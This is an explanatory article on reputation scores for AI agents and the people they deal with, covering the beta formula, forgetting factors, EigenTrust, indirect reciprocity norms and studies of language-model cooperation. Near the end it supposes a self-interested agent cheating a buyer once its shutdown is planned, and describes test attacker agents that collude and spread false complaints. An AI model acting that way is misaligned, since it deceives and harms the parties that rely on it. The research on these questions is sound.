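# Should AI agents keep reputation scores on the humans and agents they deal with?

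## What is a reputation score, and how is it calculated?

A reputation score is a number, rank or label that sums up someone's past conduct in order to predict their future conduct. Auction sites such as eBay brought these scores to the web. Buyers and sellers rated each other after a sale, and the site showed the combined ratings to future traders. Credit bureaus similarly calculate scores from payment histories. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) explains that online trade needs reputation scores because, when strangers trade at a distance, it is often unclear which country's law applies, and going to court often costs more than the goods are worth. A record of past dealings therefore has to partly replace a contract.

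AI agents have reopened the debate about reputation scores. An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks for somebody, such as booking, buying or bargaining. Many agents store what happened in earlier tasks and could easily use those records to score the humans and other agents they meet. Research on cooperation gives reasons to keep such scores, but the widespread objection to scoring people gives reasons not to.

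Suppose a householder asks a personal AI assistant to get a leaking boiler fixed. The assistant hires a human plumber and orders a valve from an AI agent that handles sales for a parts seller. The householder is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The plumber and the seller's agent are counterparts, the parties that the assistant deals with and might keep a record on. Several kinds of record could remain after the repair.

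| Kind of storage | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of events | The raw trace of what happened | Messages, the invoice, the time the plumber arrived |
| Trust record | What one agent stores about a counterpart from its own dealings, as notes or as a number | "Good work, an hour late" |
| Pooled reputation | A score or record that several parties' reports feed and that others can see | The plumber's average across all the assistants in town |
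| User profile | What an assistant stores or infers about the person who uses it | The householder is out until five and dislikes paying deposits |

A system can collect feedback without turning it into a score. ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents, stores the feedback that clients leave but computes no official score from it. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, an agent's "score" there is whatever each reader gets by combining the entries in their own way. By contrast, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five AI agents negotiate over a series of projects, and each agent kept nothing from earlier negotiations except a private score between 0 and 1 for each of the others.

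Private and pooled records can reasonably disagree. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation", which someone might say when their first-hand knowledge outweighs the public verdict. The case for pooling is that first-hand knowledge is limited. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, argue that an agent's notes on its own tasks are of little use to anyone else, while its observations of a shared service are useful to every agent that might use it. Their system, Cairn, collects these observations from agents with no common owner, so it has to allow for some of them lying.

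### Four choices

Two reputation systems can use the same arithmetic but differ in whom they score, what data they use, who sees the scores and what consequences the scores have.

The plumber is a person with a livelihood, but the seller's agent is software, and it isn't obvious whether a valve that doesn't fit should count against the agent, the language model underneath it or the firm that runs it. The same market may well include both humans and agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) envisages hubs where they bid for the same tasks. A score for either needs a stable identity. Jøsang and Ismail assume that nobody can change theirs, which is a large assumption in an open market where fake identities are common and easy to create.

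The data may come from the assistant's own dealings with a party, other people's reports, or facts unrelated to the party's work. Even a simple count of good and bad events involves judgement. For example, one of the measures Sarker and colleagues used records how often a party voted no on a deal that failed by a single vote. It gives the same mark to an honest refusal of a poor offer and a refusal meant as sabotage.

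A reputation score may sit in one assistant's private file, be shared through something like a credit bureau, or be handled in some way in between. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a system like a credit bureau for AI agents. An issuer would compute a score from 0 to 1, sign and timestamp it, and publish it. Each issuer would keep its own formula, and several issuers could score the same agent differently. The proposal is one author's working draft and has no standing as an internet standard, but it explicitly invites companies such as Experian and Equifax to extend their business from people to agents.

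The consequences of a score can be slight (the assistant rings a different plumber next time) or severe (every assistant in town refuses this one). The extreme case is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or traits over time in a way that leads to unfair treatment or affects how they are treated in unrelated parts of life. The EU's legal definition is narrower. If the plumber's late arrivals made it harder to rent a flat, that would be social scoring in the ordinary sense, even if the score were calculated correctly.

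### The beta formula

The formula that Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002 is still in use in agent systems published in 2026, among them those of Sarker and of Chard and their colleagues. In its simplest form it is

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

where "good" and "bad" count past dealings. The added 1 and 2 come from the starting assumption. Before any dealings, the formula treats every possible rate of good conduct, from never to always, as equally likely. Each dealing then shifts the odds by the ordinary rules of probability. The result is a beta distribution, a curve over all the possible rates, and the score is its average. A counterpart with no history gets 0.5. One good dealing gives 2/3, where a simple percentage would already have announced a perfect record.

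Suppose the plumber has done 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones. The plumber's score is 9/12, or 0.75. The seller's agent has made 2 good sales and no bad ones, so its score is 3/4, also 0.75. The scores are equal, but the plumber's is based on more evidence. With A = good + 1 and B = bad + 1, the variance of the curve is AB / [(A + B)²(A + B + 1)]. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far the true rate may plausibly lie from the score. It is about 0.12 for the plumber and about 0.19 for the seller's agent. There is roughly one chance in thirty that the plumber does bad jobs more often than good ones, and one chance in eight that the seller's agent makes bad sales more often than good ones.

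An assistant that sees only "0.75" cannot tell these cases apart, so some systems publish the uncertainty or build it into the score. Chard and colleagues do both. Cairn computes a confidence value, n / (n + 3), where n is the amount of evidence, and pulls the score towards 0.5 when confidence is low. If the evidence is fresh, the plumber would score 0.69 with confidence 0.77, and the seller's agent 0.60 with confidence 0.40. A single damning report against a newcomer lowers the published score only from 0.5 to 0.458. The confidence value also distinguishes an unknown counterpart from one known to fail half the time, since both score 0.5.

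The counts do not have to be whole numbers. Jøsang and Ismail allow a dealing to count as half good and half bad, which would suit the plumber who did fine work but did it an hour late. They also allow large transactions to count for more than small ones.

### Forgetting

Plumbers grow careless and software changes overnight, so old evidence should count for less. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the existing counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new report. The i-th of n reports then carries the weight λ^(n−i). At λ = 1 nothing fades, and at λ = 0 only the latest report counts. The order of events now matters, as it does for the plumber's ten jobs:

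| λ | Two bad jobs came first | Two bad jobs came last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Faster forgetting makes the score react sooner, but it also limits how strong the evidence about anyone can become. With λ = 0.9, all the reports together never count for more than ten fresh ones, so even a plumber who never fails again can't score above about 0.92. With λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.75.

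This version discounts old reports only when new ones arrive, so a plumber nobody has hired for a year keeps the same score. Cairn discounts them as time passes. Its evidence loses half its weight every three days, so the plumber's average would fall from 0.75 to 0.71 after three idle days and 0.62 after nine, moving toward the 0.5 of a stranger. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks both parameters of the curve in proportion. The plumber's average would then stay at 0.75 while the uncertainty grew; halving the parameters raises the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.16. That seems more accurate, since an idle plumber has given nobody a reason to think worse of the work. Cairn's three-day half-life may suit a web service that can break overnight, but it would erase nearly everything the assistant had learned about a tradesperson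 whom a household calls twice a year.

### Weighing the reporters: EigenTrust

One way to pool reports under the beta formula is to add everyone's good and bad counts together, but this gives a rival's complaint the same weight as a customer's. The usual remedy is a weighted average, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives in its general form. The difficulty is then choosing the weights. Jøsang and Ismail let the assistant weight reporters by its own experience with them. Under their formula, a good report from a source with three good marks and no bad ones counts as half a report, and one from an unknown source counts as nothing. This works as long as the assistant has dealt with the reporters before.

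Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina's *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* presents a way to weigh all the reporters at once. It was designed for networks where users swapped files directly and some planted fakes. A participant scores highly if other high-scoring participants trust it, much as Google's PageRank ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. This definition is circular, but repeating the calculation a few times is enough for the scores to settle.

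1. Each participant i subtracts its bad dealings with j from its good ones. If the result is negative, it becomes zero.
2. Participant i divides each result by the total of its results, so that the trust it hands out adds up to 1. The share that goes to j is c_ij. Nobody can gain influence by giving friends enormous ratings.
3. The shares form a table C, in which row i shows how participant i divides its trust.
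4. Everyone gets a provisional standing. The list of standings is t, and it also adds up to 1.
5. The system recalculates the standings with t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap, puts the new t back into the right-hand side, and repeats until the numbers stop moving.

In the product Cᵀt, where Cᵀ is the table C with rows and columns swapped, participant j's new standing is the sum of every reporter's share c_ij multiplied by that reporter's own standing. Reports from participants with higher standing therefore count for more. The list p contains the participants the system trusts from the start, such as its founders, and the constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust returns to them in every round.

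A small example shows what a and p do. Four agents trade with one another. Agent 1 has dealt only with agent 2, and those deals went well. Agent 2 has had four good deals with agent 1 and one with agent 3. Agents 3 and 4 collude and praise only each other. If a is zero, trust flows from the honest pair to the colluders through agent 2's one good deal with agent 3 and never flows back, so the colluders end up with all of it. If a is 0.2 and agent 1 is the founder, the scores of agents 1 to 4 settle at about 0.41, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.12. The colluders then hold about a quarter of the trust, which is still more than they deserve.

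In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the scores for a network of 1,000 participants settled in fewer than ten rounds of calculation. Even when unorganised cheats made up as much as 70 per cent of the network, only around 10 per cent of downloads were fake, and most of those came from honest users who passed on bad files by mistake. When participants always chose the most trusted source, one source gradually took over almost all the traffic. Choosing sources in proportion to their scores, with a 10 per cent chance reserved for those at zero, spread the traffic more evenly and gave newcomers a chance to be chosen.

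The algorithm's designers acknowledge several weaknesses. Standing is purely relative, so two participants with equal shares may both be excellent or both mediocre. The scores don't distinguish a stranger from a known cheat, since both receive zero. The algorithm also relies on every pre-trusted participant being outside the conspiracy.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that whoever serves well also reports honestly. Jøsang separates trust in someone's work from trust in their recommendations, and warns that trust passes along a chain only while the purpose stays the same. If Alice trusts Bob with her child and Bob trusts Eric with his car, Alice still knows nothing about how well Eric would look after a child. In the boiler case, the best plumber in town might be the worst judge of other plumbers, because they are competitors. The method has still spread well beyond file sharing. *EigenBench*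 (2025) uses it to weight language models' judgements of one another, and *Deliberative Curation* blends it with the beta score.

### What a single number leaves out

Averaging ratings hides how much they vary. Jøsang compares ten middling ratings with a set of five of the lowest and five of the highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, both sets produce a score of 0.5, although the first indicates consistently mediocre behavior and the second unpredictable behavior.

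A single score also hides what kind of task an agent has done. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a job to check the security of financial software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92 per cent success, as measured by automated tests. Another has less debugging experience but has done 30 security audits with 85 per cent success, and human experts checked those by hand. The second agent is plainly the better choice, but a single score favours the first because it mixes different skills, and mixes strict checks with lenient ones.

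Whether a score is high enough depends on the stakes. A score of 0.75 may be good enough for fixing a dripping tap, but reckless to rely on for a gas pipe. Jøsang gives the example of a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to use it in a fire drill but would grab it in a fire, even though their estimate of the rope is the same both times. A score based on small sales is also little evidence of how a seller will behave when a large sum is involved. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand.

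The obvious fix is to keep several scores. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate card for each kind of work, with more weight for stricter checks. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) extends PageRank to give each agent a score in every subject instead of one overall. But splitting the record leaves less evidence for each score. If the plumber's ten jobs fall evenly into five kinds of work, the assistant has only two of each. Even if both went well, it has no more evidence about the plumber's work of that kind than it had about the seller's agent after two sales.

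## Why would keeping reputations lead to cooperation?

A reputation score can predict conduct and may also improve it. A plumber who knows that customers tell each other about his work has a reason to turn up on time. Biologists and game theorists have studied this effect for decades, mainly to explain why people help strangers they will never meet again.

Most of their models start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, but both players are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The donation game is a simple version, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose plumbers sometimes need to borrow a pump for the afternoon. Lending one costs the owner 1 in lost time and saves the borrower 2. If plumbers A and B each get one chance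 to lend to the other, A's payoffs are:

| | B lends | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A lends | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| A refuses | b = 2 | 0 |

Whatever B does, A ends up better off by 1 by refusing, and the same is true for B. So two selfish plumbers both refuse and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had lent.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

Cooperating can be the better choice if A and B expect to meet again. Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows when this beats constant defection. Let w be the chance that two players meet for another round. Two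 tit-for-tat players each gain b − c per round and play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w). A constant defector gains b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore does better when w > c/b, so A and B need a better than even chance of meeting again.

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes, because one accidental refusal sets off a long run of retaliation. A more generous version responds to a refusal by cooperating with probability 1 − c/b, which is half the time in the pump example.

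People who will meet only once can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have a reputation for helping others. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published an influential model of it in 1998, and Nowak later reduced the idea to one condition. Suppose that helping takes c from the helper and gives b to the recipient, that q is the chance that a player knows the other's reputation, and that everyone helps anybody they don't know to be a defector. A player who helps nets b − c. A player who refuses gives up nothing and still gets b from those who don't know their reputation, which averages (1 − q)b. Helping therefore leaves a player better off when b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

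In the pump example, a lender nets 1 and a refuser gets 2(1 − q), where q is the share of plumbers who know who refuses. Refusing is the better policy if q is 40 per cent, because a refuser then gets 1.2, but not if q is 60 per cent, when a refuser gets only 0.8. The break-even point is one half, and it would fall to one fifth if borrowing a pump were worth 5 instead of 2.

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) distinguishes two ways information can go missing. Either nobody observes the act, or the next player doesn't know the reputation. The threshold also depends on how simple Nowak's model is. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, where reputation and help both vary by degrees, missing information mainly affected how a population settled down and did not change the overall conclusion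 about stability.

### Image scoring and the leading eight

Nowak's condition assumes that a bad reputation marks a defector. Whether it does depends on how observers judge behavior. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, observers think well of anyone who helps and badly of anyone who refuses, regardless of who asked for help.

Suppose plumber B never lends, and A refuses B for that reason. Observers who use image scoring lower A's score too. If C then refuses A because of that lower score, C's score also falls. A plumber who cares about their own reputation would do better to lend to B, but then B isn't penalized for never lending. An accidental failure to lend starts the same chain. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, describe how a single failure to help leads others to refuse, and their refusals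 lead to more, until cooperation collapses.

The usual fix is to take the recipient's reputation into account. In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that do this well. They treated a social norm as a pair of rules. An assessment rule sets the donor's new reputation based on whether the donor helped, whether the recipient was good or bad, and whether the donor was previously good or bad, which gives eight possible situations. An action rule determines whether to help, given the two reputations, which gives four. Each of the twelve situations has two possible answers, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now called the leading eight, kept cooperation going despite errors. In two of the eight, simple standing and stern judging, the donor's earlier reputation doesn't affect how an act is assessed.

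| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | All of the leading eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Good if the donor was good before; otherwise it varies |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Varies |

Under any of these eight norms, A can refuse B and stay in good standing, and B can restore a bad reputation by helping someone in good standing. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) attributes the success of the stern-judging norm to its lack of ambiguity, which combines implacable punishment with prompt forgiveness. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out mathematically which norms are stable when reputations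 are public. Its result reproduces the leading eight and covers more kinds of error.

A simpler fix is forgiveness. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) proposes "generous scoring", a strategy that considers only a player's last action, always approves of help and sometimes overlooks a refusal. If everyone follows it, no player can gain by switching to another strategy, however sophisticated.

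### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on who is good. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption and gives each player a private list. Suppose C misreads one of D's actions and concludes that D is bad. C then refuses to help D, as the norm requires. Everyone else still thinks D is good, so they think less of C for refusing. Their lower opinion of C then affects how they judge whoever deals with C next.

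In the main simulations, 50 players watched one another's donations, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each observer saw an action with 90 per cent probability and misread 5 per cent of the actions they saw. Each of the leading eight norms competed with players who always helped and players who never did, and players tended to copy whoever was earning more. Only three of the eight norms persisted, and even with those, cooperation typically stayed below 70 per cent. Stern judging did especially badly. In a larger mixed population, its followers had a good opinion of about half the players of every type, including the constant defectors, so their judgements were no better than chance.

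Fujimoto and Ohtsuki traced much of the difference between the norms to how an observer should judge a good person who helps a bad one. Under four of the leading eight norms, the observer judges the helper good. Two observers who disagree about the recipient then still agree about the donor, so a mistake about one person doesn't spread to the next. When errors are rare, nearly everyone cooperates. But players who help everyone also keep excellent reputations under these norms. If a recipient gains more than about twice what the donor gives up, these players gain more from their reputations than they lose by helping cheats. They then displace the players who discriminate, which allows defectors to spread.

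The other four norms disapprove of a good person who helps a bad one. This exposes indiscriminate helpers, but it also lets disagreements spread. Two of these norms limit the spread by approving when a bad person helps another bad person, and they reach about 80 per cent cooperation over a wider range of benefits and costs. Stern judging and one other norm disapprove of that as well, and they reach at most 50 per cent. The simulations by Hilbe and colleagues fit this explanation: when the benefit b was five times the cost c, the most successful norm was consistent standing, one of the two that reach about 80 per cent.

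Schmid (2021) tested three remedies for the leading eight in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2018 study. Letting observers occasionally forgive a bad act made things worse, because observers forgave different people and so disagreed more. Letting donors occasionally help people they considered bad did less harm, since everyone could see it, but the norms still failed to become established. Finer scores worked much better. Players kept a running score for each other player and called someone good if the score was above a threshold, so a single misreading rarely changed the label. Four of the leading eight then produced high cooperation even with a lot of noise. This is a reason to prefer a graded score, such as the beta formula, to a plain label of good or bad.

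In *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), Hilbe mentions early numerical evidence that communication between observers reduces errors and increases cooperation. This supports pooling reputations over keeping private trust records, provided that the reports are accurate. Schmid and colleagues found that successful strategies use other people's reports only when those reports are reliable enough, and otherwise rely on personal experience.

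### Groups

Many joint projects involve more than two parties. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to the public goods game, in which each player can pay 1 into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by R and split equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. With three players and R = 2, each gains 1 if all contribute. If one player contributes nothing, that player gains 1.33 and the other two gain 0.33 each.

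Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of assessment rule and action rule for three players. With errors of each kind at 2 per cent, 128 combinations kept more than 90 per cent of the payoff of full cooperation and were the only cooperative combinations still stable at R = 1.1, when contributing barely benefits even the group. All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player contributes if both of the others are in good standing, and a good player withholds if exactly one of them is bad. If good players withheld only when both others were bad, as the analogy with the donation game might suggest, a defector who appeared in a cooperative population would go on profiting, because nearly all the people it played alongside would be good. The principle also holds for four players. When Wei and colleagues asked language models to judge such cases, the models were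 mostly too lenient to apply it.

The rule hurts players who did nothing wrong. If A withholds a contribution because B is in bad standing, C loses a share of it too. This happens more often in larger groups. If one player in ten is in bad standing, a good player meets at least one of them in 19 per cent of three-player games and 27 per cent of four-player games.

A population can also get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. In the two-player models, it returns to the same level of good standing wherever it starts. With three players, 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point. Cooperation recovers if the share of players in good standing starts above that point, but almost everyone ends up bad if it starts below. This happens because bad players have too few chances to regain good standing. In the strictest cases, they can do so only by contributing alongside two good players.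 That chance exists in 81 per cent of groups when 90 per cent of players are in good standing, but in only 1 per cent of groups when 10 per cent are. A population that has collapsed may therefore stay collapsed even after the errors that caused it become rarer.

The danger arises only under norms that make it hard to recover from a bad reputation, and only when false bad marks far outnumber false good ones. For one of these norms, Wei and colleagues found no tipping point as long as false bad marks were at most about 20 times as common as false good ones. They recommend giving people with bad reputations a fair second chance and limiting the spread of unfounded accusations.

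### What the models assume

These results don't show that reputations will create cooperation where there is none. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, both in Nowak's model and, under any norm, in that of Wei and colleagues, because a lone helper gives something up and gets nothing back. Nowak's payoffs imply that cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up more than c(1 − q)/[q(b − c)] of the population. With the pump, that is two thirds when q = 0.6 and one quarter when q = 0.8, so better information makes cooperation easier to start as well as to keep.

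Cooperation also requires that the game have no known last round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated donation game in which no pair meets twice. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to help in it, since no later partner will see the record. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. Without a known end, selfish players can sustain cooperation if the record is public and a payoff in the next round is worth at least c/b of the same payoff now, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. Truthful reports by recipients can replace the public record. If recipients all lie, cooperation collapses, and if only the two parties to a deal learn what happened, the only equilibrium is for nobody to help.

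In most of these models, observers make mistakes but don't lie, and every player keeps one identity for life, so nobody can escape a bad record by taking a new name. Players also have no way to refuse a record, see what it contains or appeal against it.

In this theory, a norm is successful if average payoffs are high and defectors can't spread, but such a norm can still be very unjust to individuals. Schmid reports results for a population split equally among norm-followers, unconditional helpers and constant defectors. Under consistent standing, the norm that did best in the 2018 simulations, followers had a good opinion of each other only 57 per cent of the time, and of the unconditional helpers, who never intended to refuse anyone, only 63 per cent of the time.

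## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can see reputations?

AI agents usually cooperate more when they can see reputations, but the size of the effect varies widely. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents that hardly ever cooperated without information about each other's past conduct reached between about a quarter of full cooperation and nearly all of it once they had that information. The players were all programs, mostly language models, so the results are evidence about records that agents keep on other agents, but only weak evidence about records on people.

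### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran the broadest of these experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels, so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the choice. The models played four games:

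- In the prisoner's dilemma, the cost and benefit of cooperating are the same as in the pump example.
- In the public goods game, there are three players and the pot grows by half.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money. The other player, who can't see that decision, chooses whether to share the returns.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both sellers receive the lower one, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the dearer one. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which pushes the price down to 2.

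When the models played each game only once, all but GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in several ways. In repeated play, a model met the same partners every round and saw everyone's moves from the last three rounds. Under reputation, it met new partners at random and saw each partner's last three games. A deeper version of reputation also showed the earlier games of the partner's past partners, and so on. In all three cases, the researchers told the models there was an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and calculated that this was more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Under mediation, players could hand their move to a third party that had announced its plan in advance. Under contracts, they could agree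 on payments that depended on their moves.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what everyone earns if all defect and 1 is what everyone earns if all cooperate.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, deeper history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
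| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation helped, but less than any other mechanism, and its effect depended heavily on the game. In the trust game, the simple version of reputation achieved two thirds of the possible gain. In the traveler's dilemma, it did no better than no mechanism.

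The models also played the stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating as long as the other player cooperates too. Simple reputation did better than every other mechanism in this game, with an average payoff of 4.96 out of 5, compared with 3.67 with no mechanism. This suggests that the models could use a record to reassure themselves about a partner. A record was much less effective when they could gain by cheating a cooperative partner.

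The comparison with repeated play may not hold for people. Tewolde and colleagues point to a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. But that experiment used a different kind of indirect reciprocity, in which people who received help passed it on to someone else.

### Two odd results

The models did worse with the deeper history, although in theory it should have helped, since only it can show whether a partner's refusal was justified. The averages of 0.32 and 0.23 have wide margins of error, about 0.14 and 0.10, but the gap in the trust game is too large to dismiss. One likely reason is that the prompt showed the deeper history as games nested several levels deep, and language models often handle long histories badly.

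Extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma support the same conclusion. Cooperation was 0.54 when the models saw two past rounds, 0.36 when they saw three and 0.41 when they saw four. Under simple reputation, cooperation also fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, even though a higher chance should make a good reputation more valuable. Neither change had much effect on cooperation in repeated play.

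Oddly, models also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. Timing may partly explain this. Partners lack a history only in the first round, so the gap could reflect a general decline in cooperation after that round. But the models' written reasoning also suggests that they weren't rewarding good conduct. They sometimes gave reciprocity as a reason for a move in repeated play, but not in the games with reputation, where they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58 per cent of decisions.

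The models did punish bad conduct, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. This isn't enough to sustain indirect reciprocity, because a good reputation is worth earning only if other players treat its owner better. If customers avoid bad plumbers but are no more likely to hire good ones than unknown ones, a plumber gains little from a good record.

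### The test that reputation could not take

The averages are for a population in which all six models are equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. Starting from equal shares, they gave the more successful models a larger share at each of 1,000 steps. The average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repeated play, and to 1.00 under mediation and contracts. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the few cooperators disappeared from the population.

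The calculation requires a table of what each model earns against every other model. The researchers couldn't build one for reputation, because partners change every round and a model's earnings from one partner depend on what both did earlier with others. So 0.32 is a fair estimate of how well reputation works among this mix of models, some of them weak, but it may underestimate how well reputation would work after users had abandoned the weaker ones. The large improvement under repeated play shows how much a few weak models can hold back the rest.

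### RepuNet

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), reported much larger effects. Their system, RepuNet, had 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. After each game, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner and gave the partner a score from −1 to 1. It also updated a judgement of its own standing and decided whether to stay connected to that partner. It could then pass on gossip to another agent, which rated the gossip's credibility before changing its opinion. The language model made all these decisions in response to prompts, and no formula calculated the scores.

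The agents faced three situations. The first was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents decided whether to join a scheme to cut their electricity use, which would help the community but inconvenience them. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the returns on an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could then keep to the agreement or break it. The researchers ran each situation five times and switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the rate of cooperation in the last five rounds.

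| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With RepuNet, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 95 per cent for both Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 10 and 25 per cent respectively without it.

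In RepuNet, gossip added only two to four percentage points, about the size of the margin of error. Nearly all the benefit came from the trust records that agents built from their own dealings. RepuNet is therefore good evidence for private trust records but offers little support for pooled reputation. Gossip may have added so little partly because about 90 per cent of it was positive, so it would have given listeners few warnings about cheats.

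The design also made cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described half of the agents as altruistic and half as self-interested, so the cooperation rate would have been 50 per cent if they had all followed their descriptions. The rate was 9 per cent without RepuNet, which means that most of the altruists stopped cooperating, and 93 per cent with it, which suggests that most of the self-interested agents cooperated. The effect is real, but cooperation has a much better start in a population that is half altruistic than in one where everyone is self-interested.

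Agents could also avoid partners they distrusted. Over time, agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and left the defectors isolated. Ren and colleagues didn't test a version in which agents kept reputations but had to accept any partner they were given, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing who was reliable and how much came from being able to avoid those who weren't.

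### Gossip among selfish agents

Zhu and colleagues removed both advantages. In their donation game, every agent was self-interested, partners were random and no pair met twice, so an agent could learn about a new partner only from gossip. After each decision to help or refuse, the recipient sent a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Later donors could read all the messages before they chose.

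The researchers tested eight models, five times each. Without gossip, six of the models never cooperated, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. With gossip, five models cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time, including DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, which always did. Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated between 60 and 73 per cent of the time, with large differences between runs. Across all eight models, the average cooperation rate rose from about 6 to 86 per cent. Gossip also raised payoffs in an investment game and in a simulated market where sellers chose the quality of their products.

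The models trained to reason step by step followed the incentives closely. When the game had a known last round, most of them refused to help even when players could gossip, as the theory predicts for selfish players. They cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more. Some ordinary chat models cooperated even when it wasn't in their interest. An agent that cooperates only to protect its reputation may stop when its reputation no longer matters to it. For example, such an agent working for a seller would have little reason to send the right valve if its owner planned to shut it down next week.

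Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected and never gossiped, and the others helped it less and less as bad reports built up. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and made false complaints about everyone else. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience. But the attackers were a fixed pair and couldn't create new identities.

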